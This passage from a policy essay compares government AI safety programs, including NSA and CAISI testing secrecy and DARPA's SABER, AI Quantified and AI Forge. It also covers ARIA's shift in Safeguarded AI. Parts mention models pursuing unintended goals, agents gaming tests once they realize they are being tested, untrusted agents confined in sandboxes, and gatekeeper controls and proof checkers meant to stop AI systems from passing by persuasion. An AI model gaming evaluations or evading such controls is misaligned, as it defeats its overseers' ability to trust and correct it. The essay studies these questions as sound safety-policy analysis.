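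VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. But the NSA also wants to use the models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A high score on a hacking test would worry a safety regulator but make a model more attractive to a spy agency. IARPA's separate test teams are meant to avoid this kind of conflict.

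Outsiders can't tell how well the NSA handles this conflict. The White House finished the program's detailed framework in August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the AI Now Institute objects that, judging from leaks, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The public order gives this objection some support, because it requires only tests of hacking ability, and a model could pass all of those while pursuing goals its developer never intended.

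Outsiders also can't easily tell how voluntary the program is. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can't see or contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program," he wrote, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). "You can't decline the label." VandeHei, who compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, companies are complying with requests that the order doesn't require them to accept. They may have had excellent reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether those models were dangerous or the tests were sound.

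### What secrecy costs

Bad tests stay in use longer when few people can examine them. Outside researchers could find the flaw in R-Judge's main score because the benchmark's data and scoring formula were public. A classified benchmark with the same flaw might mislead officials for years.

The agency can make a secret test somewhat easier to trust by publishing, before testing begins, a hash of the test file, which is a short string of characters computed from it. Changing even one question would change the hash, so an inspector with a clearance could later recompute it and confirm that the agency had not swapped the questions after seeing the results. The hash wouldn't show that the questions were any good, so the inspector would also need to read them and be free to publish a general criticism.

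Clearances also shut out many people who could help. The Senate bill's trial for sharing threat warnings is open only to American citizens who develop or run AI systems and supply them to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. That excludes foreign researchers at American universities, as well as Americans who study these threats but don't supply such systems. Allied governments can lose out too, since they would have to guess, as Axios notes, how the White House planned to carry out its testing policy.

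The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends faster clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or one-time briefings on particular secrets. This would help a company defend itself against a known threat. It would do less for research, because someone who learns a secret in a briefing can't publish a paper that depends on it.

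Under the bill, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would offer companies and academics a subsidized, secure place to study AI systems, including unreleased models if their developers agree. The NSA could restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developers' secrets. Allowing publication by default is much better than secrecy by default, though the exception for developers' secrets could turn out to be wide, as METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions suggests.

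Secrecy also slows the spread of defenses. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. The order came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

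Budd also accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical, and the two positions are compatible. CAISI could report that a model gave useful help with 30% of requests about biological weapons without publishing the requests or answers. The public would learn that the danger was real, other developers could check their own models, and a would-be attacker would learn little beyond which model to try. That risk would shrink if CAISI gave the developer time to fix the problem before publishing.

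### What to keep secret, and for how long

These cases suggest keeping particular facts secret, usually for a limited time, and leaving the rest of the program open:

| Part of the work | Who should not see it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about building weapons | anyone who doesn't need them for the test | indefinitely |
| Sources of threat intelligence | anyone outside the agency | while exposure could harm the source |
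| Flaws in systems that people are using | anyone who can't help fix them | until there is a fix, or a deadline passes |
| Test questions and test models | the teams and companies under test | until the tester retires them |
| What a test measures and how it is scored | nobody | no secrecy needed |
| Overall results and error rates | nobody | at most a short delay for repairs |

Whether to publish the threshold for calling a model dangerous is a harder question. A company that knew the threshold might aim to land just below it. But it could do that only by making the model less capable or by hiding some of its abilities, which testers have to look for anyway. Publishing the threshold would let outsiders argue about whether it was set correctly, which is probably worth the risk.

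The case for secrecy is weakest for research on unintended goals. Testers may need to hide their scenarios, since a model trained on descriptions of a test could recognize it, but they can seal the scenarios without classifying the research. The rest of the work seldom involves weapon designs or foreign sources. Researchers also have no known correct answers to check their results against, so criticism from other researchers is one of the few ways to find errors.

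## ARPA-style programs for AI safety in the United States and Britain

Research on unintended goals needs open criticism, but someone also has to decide what to fund and when to stop. DARPA gives most of that authority to one program manager for a few years, and IARPA copied the arrangement. Programs run this way are usually called ARPA-style, because DARPA began in 1958 as the Advanced Research Projects Agency. The United States and Britain now have several such programs for AI safety or assurance, and their designs differ considerably.

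### Where the model fits

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe the ARPA model as a flexible organization whose program directors have real authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They think it suits research that meets three conditions:

- The research serves a mission and does not simply add to knowledge.
- The technology is near the start of its "S-curve". Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits.
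- The innovation system is inefficient, so companies and ordinary grants leave good ideas undeveloped.

AI safety has a mission, but a mission helps a manager only if she can tell which projects serve it. A battery program can aim for 50% more energy density. Stopping models from pursuing goals that nobody chose is just as clear a purpose, but it doesn't come with a way to measure progress.

Much of the field is also at an early stage. Researchers have some methods for reading a model's internal signals or catching a saboteur in an audit, but these are crude enough that a few good teams could plausibly improve them a lot. Parts of alignment theory may not have a technique to improve yet, and long-term grants probably suit those parts better. Training models to refuse harmful requests is further along, and companies work on it for every release.

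The condition about inefficiency is the hardest to judge. AI companies pay for safety research themselves and have the best models and the most computing power. A public program adds most where a company has little reason to act, for instance because the results would help its rivals equally or might delay a release. But a gap that exists when the manager writes the call for proposals can close before the program ends. Britain's ARIA requires that a program's goal be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", a phrase Ammann repeats in *Safeguarded AI*. In 2025, ARIA ended a large part of its AI program based on much the same consideration.

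### GARD, SABER and AI Quantified

DARPA's work on AI assurance first focused on attackers, and its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program looked for defenses against inputs altered to fool a model. The attacks were getting stronger while requiring less knowledge of the target, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

GARD did well if judged by the handover of its tools. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by March 2024 DARPA had given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. DARPA planned to pass on more as the program wound down that year. A DARPA official called the program's defenses state of the art.

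Even so, DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Both statements can be true, because a customer can adopt a tool without learning how much it improves safety. Researchers had demonstrated attacks and defenses in simulations and controlled physical tests, but nobody had shown what an enemy could do to a working military vehicle.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to target self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a program of about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises on ground vehicles, and then the same exercises on drones. At the end, staff write up the tactics and procedures that worked.

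The program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the sensors, data links or surroundings. He added that companies were testing their language models but not the older kinds of machine learning inside military systems, which is a fair argument that the market was leaving a gap. Cyber Command, the NSA and the Pentagon's operational test office are partners, so the likely users are involved from the start.

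SABER's main product is meant to be a capable team with a repeatable process. This is sensible to fund when the systems under test keep changing, because a good red team can move on to the next vehicle, while a detector built for one kind of model may be useless on another. However, the program deals with enemy attacks, so it would not show whether a vehicle's software might do something harmful without being attacked.

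DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) is more ambitious and closer to IARPA's template. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), states that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and can't do "do not currently exist". DARPA wanted mathematics that would predict a model's performance on problems outside the test.

The call separates theory from evaluation. Some teams work out the mathematics and others check it on real models, and no organization can do both. A government team helps develop the tests. The evaluators also fine-tune open models to "close" them, presumably so that the theory teams face models they have not seen. The program has two 18-month phases, each ending in an evaluation, with progress meetings in between.

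For individual problems, DARPA set a target that a theory could easily miss, which is that a prediction should be within 5% of the test value. If a model scores 80% on some unseen problems, for example, any prediction from 76% to 84% passes.

It is less useful for safety, where the interesting cases are those in which success rates are near 100%. If a model succeeds on 95.5% of tasks, a team that predicted 100% would pass despite missing 45 failures in every 1,000 tasks. DARPA could avoid this by also scoring predictions of the failure rate, a harder test that would be closer to what a buyer needs to know.

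DARPA also named the test models in advance. Evaluators were to use open models such as Llama, plus at least one from a list that included phi-2, a small Microsoft language model from 2023. The call gave January 2025 as the start date for budgeting, so the program would end around January 2028. If the mathematics is as general as DARPA hopes, testing it on old models is fine, but a buyer would still want to see it work on a current one. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes one team's tools for generating new test items, which should at least keep the test questions up to date.

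### AI Forge

AI Forge, DARPA's newest program, comes much closer to AI safety in the full sense. DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds research at American universities, launched it on June 1, 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), they did so because many of the problems that matter most for national security have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them. This rationale is almost identical to the inefficiency condition.

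DARPA's *AI Forge* roadmap came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. It lists 15 challenges, five each in interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control (keeping the model within limits) and robustness against attack.

Several of the control challenges are about models that go wrong without an enemy. One covers models whose training objective failed to capture what people wanted, and models that learned something in training that causes errors in new situations. In another, on sandboxes that confine AI agents, DARPA wants researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. An interpretability challenge also covers how to judge AI-generated science that is beyond human experts, where there may be no known answer. IARPA's programs have barely addressed such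 questions.

Each project lasts 12 months. DARPA told universities to expect between $750,000 and $3 million or more per project, although GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, including overhead. In addition to this funding, projects receive computing power and access to companies' models. The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. A university can submit one five-page proposal per round, and the teams with the best proposals present their ideas at a Pitch Day. New rounds and revisions to DARPA's list of challenges are due about every six months.

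On paper, this program seems to depart from the ARPA model, because a governing council selects the teams. Azoulay and his coauthors put a program director's freedom to choose near the center of the model, and Matheny thought group review was a bad way to pick research. But the program's sponsors, which include the military services, Cyber Command and IARPA, may be more willing to use the results if the council gives them a say in which projects go ahead.

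The testing worries me... 

more than the selection does. Projects end with a demonstration to the council, and the public rules mention no separate test team. National laboratories, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated centers cannot join the project teams, and those are the places where IARPA finds its testers. Demonstrations without a common test were what John Pierce complained about in speech research. CAISI could fill the gap, since it is already a partner and testing models is its job.

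DARPA has a decent reason for not setting a test. The roadmap states that results from today's fixed benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance", and that capable agents can game a test once they realize they are in one. One challenge is therefore to develop evaluations that do predict performance, and another is to develop measures of robustness good enough to support a decision to deploy. It makes sense to develop these tests before grading anyone on them. But the roadmap sets no numerical targets for the researchers developing them either, so it will be hard to tell in a year whether they have succeeded.

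DARPA also states the program's hypothesis in terms of adoption rather than safety, proposing that early-stage research in these areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Adoption could rise because the systems had become safer, or because officials had become more comfortable with them. One robustness challenge, on models that keep learning after deployment, is based on the premise that the military benefits outweigh the risks, which a safety researcher might have wanted to investigate first.

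DARPA also offers AI companies a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Their knowledge would be very useful, but a company that helps write the tests for its own products has a conflict of interest. It would be worth having outsiders build at least some of the tests.

The rules also limit who can lead the research. The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident at an American university or military academy, and must spend at least 20% of working time on the project. Much alignment research happens in nonprofits and companies, which can take part only as partners or subcontractors. DARPA has a separate small pilot for alignment researchers, AICRAFT. It can test cheaply whether researchers DARPA doesn't usually work with can do useful work for the agency, but it is too small to make up for their absence from the main program.

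AI Forge has a promising list of questions, but nobody can judge the answers yet. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's program has a longer history, and it includes a large change of plan. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its first director, set out to replace statistical evidence about AI systems with mathematical guarantees. An ordinary evaluation tries a finite list of questions and estimates how often the model does something unsafe. Dalrymple wanted a statement of this form:

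for every starting condition *C* in an infinite set, P(unsafe outcome, given *C*) ≤ *p*

The guarantee would cover every situation in the set, including those nobody had tried, provided the mathematical model of the world was right. Testing can't establish this, because an AI model could pass a million test questions and fail on the next.

His plan was to surround a powerful AI system with a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only where someone could prove the action safe enough. The work had three parts, and Dalrymple gave each one a skeptic to refute:

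| Part | The skeptic's claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | a tool that experts in power grids or epidemics can use to write such specifications |
| Machine learning | a provably safe system could not compete | a controller with proven limits that outperforms ordinary ones in simulation |
| Applications | nobody would use it | an organization that runs one in practice |

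This is good program design because each part could fail separately, and people would learn something from the failure. The larger hope was riskier. Dalrymple argued that countries might find it rational to agree on the safer path if provably safe AI could arrive within about 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The program began in mid-2024 with £59 million. ARIA said it intended to give £18 million of it, about 30%, to a single nonprofit that would do the machine learning. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

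In late 2025, shortly before those proposals were due, ARIA cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, which was consistent with METR's measurements. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that the nonprofit was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

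The applications part also changed. ARIA had planned a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, hoping to show a safer alternative to releasing powerful models to everyone. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. The agency dropped the second round and moved the focus to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continued, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

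Nora Ammann then took over as program director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and published a new plan in May 2026. The £18 million has gone into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it meets a specification. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient.

IARPA cuts teams that miss their targets, whereas ARIA cancelled a whole line of research before awarding the main funding of £18 million, because it expected companies to do the work anyway. It seems to have decided this in a couple of conversations. A government with less faith in its managers would probably have made the award. The applicants lost months of work, but that is a much smaller waste than spending £18 million and several years on the research would have been.

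The decision's weakness is that it rested largely on a forecast by the program's designer. He had supporting data from METR, and he is more credible because he was arguing to cancel his own plan, but the machine learning work had not failed any test set by ARIA. If commercial models had stopped improving in 2026, the program would have lacked a part it needed.

The purpose has also shifted. The 2024 plan was meant to make powerful AI systems themselves safe to use, while the current one mostly makes other software harder for criminals, foreign states or misaligned models to attack. This work is valuable, and it doesn't require knowing what a model's goals are, but it doesn't help anyone find out what they are.

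ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now has a problem that is unusually easy to score. It invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. A small, trusted checker verifies each proof, so neither a team nor an AI agent can pass by persuasion. Because a valid proof may be about the wrong property, a separate red team then attacks the finished software. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and may decide to fund none of them.

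HACMS, a DARPA program of the 2010s, is a precedent for this pairing. Ammann notes that its software, which was backed by proofs, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS, now runs ARIA. Such proofs have taken so much expert labor that few people have attempted them on large systems, but AI agents may change that.

Set side by side, the programs differ most in how they check the work:

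| Program | Who chooses the teams | Length | Check on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Quantified | DARPA | two phases of 18 months | separate teams compare predictions with test results |
| SABER | DARPA | about two years | attacks on real ground vehicles and drones |
| AI Forge | a governing council | 12 months per project | a demonstration to the council |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | a proof checker and a red team |

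### Proposals that governments have not adopted

Two American proposals would fill gaps in these programs. One, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is for a federal office for AI challenges. The office would adopt the ARPA model's final test but could largely do without a manager who hires and drops teams, since people the government isn't paying can enter a public challenge. This approach would suit problems with clear answers, but it would do little for research in which the hard part is working out what to ask.

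The institute budgets $5 million for each new evaluation, more than three times the first-round cap on an AI Forge project. If that estimate is about right, a university team that takes on one of AI Forge's evaluation challenges can probably produce a prototype, but not a large sealed test that other people can rely on. DARPA could deal with this by giving a few evaluation projects much more money than the rest.

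The Federation of American Scientists' plan to turn CAISI into a larger center takes very little from the ARPA model, because the staff would be permanent and would mostly test models in-house. It resembles a permanent version of IARPA's testing half. Even the low estimate of its annual cost, $67 million, is not far from what ARIA is spending on the entire Safeguarded AI program.

The two ideas would work well with AI Forge. The office could pay for tests, the center could run them on sealed data, and university teams could compete on them, all without a new research agency.

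A new civilian agency devoted to AI safety would have safety as its mission, which DARPA can't offer. DARPA serves the military, and its programs will tend to favor systems that the military wants to deploy. The new agency could fund research whose most useful result might be a reason not to deploy a system. But it would need a law, a budget, a director and a first set of managers before it funded anyone, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

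### Fixed terms and the pace of AI

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much a delay costs. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On its largely software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the rate held, growth over *m* months would be 2 to the power *m*/3.6:

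| Time | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | between revisions of AI Forge's challenges | 3 times |
| 12 months | an AI Forge project | 10 times |
| 18 months | one phase of AI Quantified | 32 times |
| 24 months | SABER | 100 times |
| 36 months | all of AI Quantified | 1,000 times |
| 48 months | a typical older IARPA program | 10,000 times |

The last rows should not be taken literally. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Tenfold growth would bring that to 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which is easy enough to imagine. Ten-thousandfold growth would bring it to about 135 working years, and it isn't clear what such a task would be or how METR would test it. If the doubling time were twice as long, growth over four years would drop from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold.

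Safety methods also become obsolete at different rates as tasks get longer. But even a hundredfold increase in task length would be a serious problem for a program that had fixed its test models at the start. TrojAI is the obvious example: IARPA presented it to bidders in February 2019, and its first round on large language models came more than five years later.

A shorter program would not necessarily have done better. A 12-month TrojAI would have ended with image classifiers. TrojAI reached language models because it was still running and because IARPA had extended it to new kinds of model in 2022. The plan was only partly responsible for the delay, since researchers had few large language models they could inspect and modify before 2023.

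A project's length can also understate the delay between choosing a problem and getting results. AI Forge's projects take a year, but the companies and agencies agreed on the problems at a workshop in January 2026. If the first projects start at the end of 2026, their results will arrive almost two years after the workshop, by which time task length would have grown about 80-fold at METR's rate. Faster contracting might therefore help more than shorter research. Revising the problem list every six months should help later rounds, but a team that has already started can't do much with a new list.

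This arithmetic leaves out the harm that short projects can do to foundational work. A doctoral student needs four or five years, and hiring a postdoctoral researcher can use up a good part of a one-year grant. A professor who must demonstrate something in 12 months will sensibly choose a question she can answer in that time. One AI Forge challenge aims at a broadly applicable "causal science of model behavior", which would be very hard to produce in a year on 20% of a professor's time. DARPA may fund follow-up projects, but researchers can't plan on that when the list of challenges changes twice a year.

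The argument that AI is moving too fast for long projects is strongest for work that depends on particular models. A detector trained on last year's models may be useless on this year's. A definition, a proof checker or a system for running sealed tests stays useful much longer, and some of these become more valuable as models improve. For example, NIST's testing procedure lasted throughout TrojAI, while the early detectors fell behind.

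ARIA roughly followed this line when it changed its plan, dropping the machine learning work that commercial models were about to overtake and keeping its contracts for theory and tools unchanged. A safety program could plan for this from the start by funding foundational work for four years and letting the manager replace the test models and attack scenarios every six months. The manager would need the authority to replace them without issuing a new call for proposals, and the original call would have to avoid naming the models.

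Results also have to remain useful after the program that paid for them ends. Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann lists among her open questions who will maintain the tools, write the documentation and set the standards after that.
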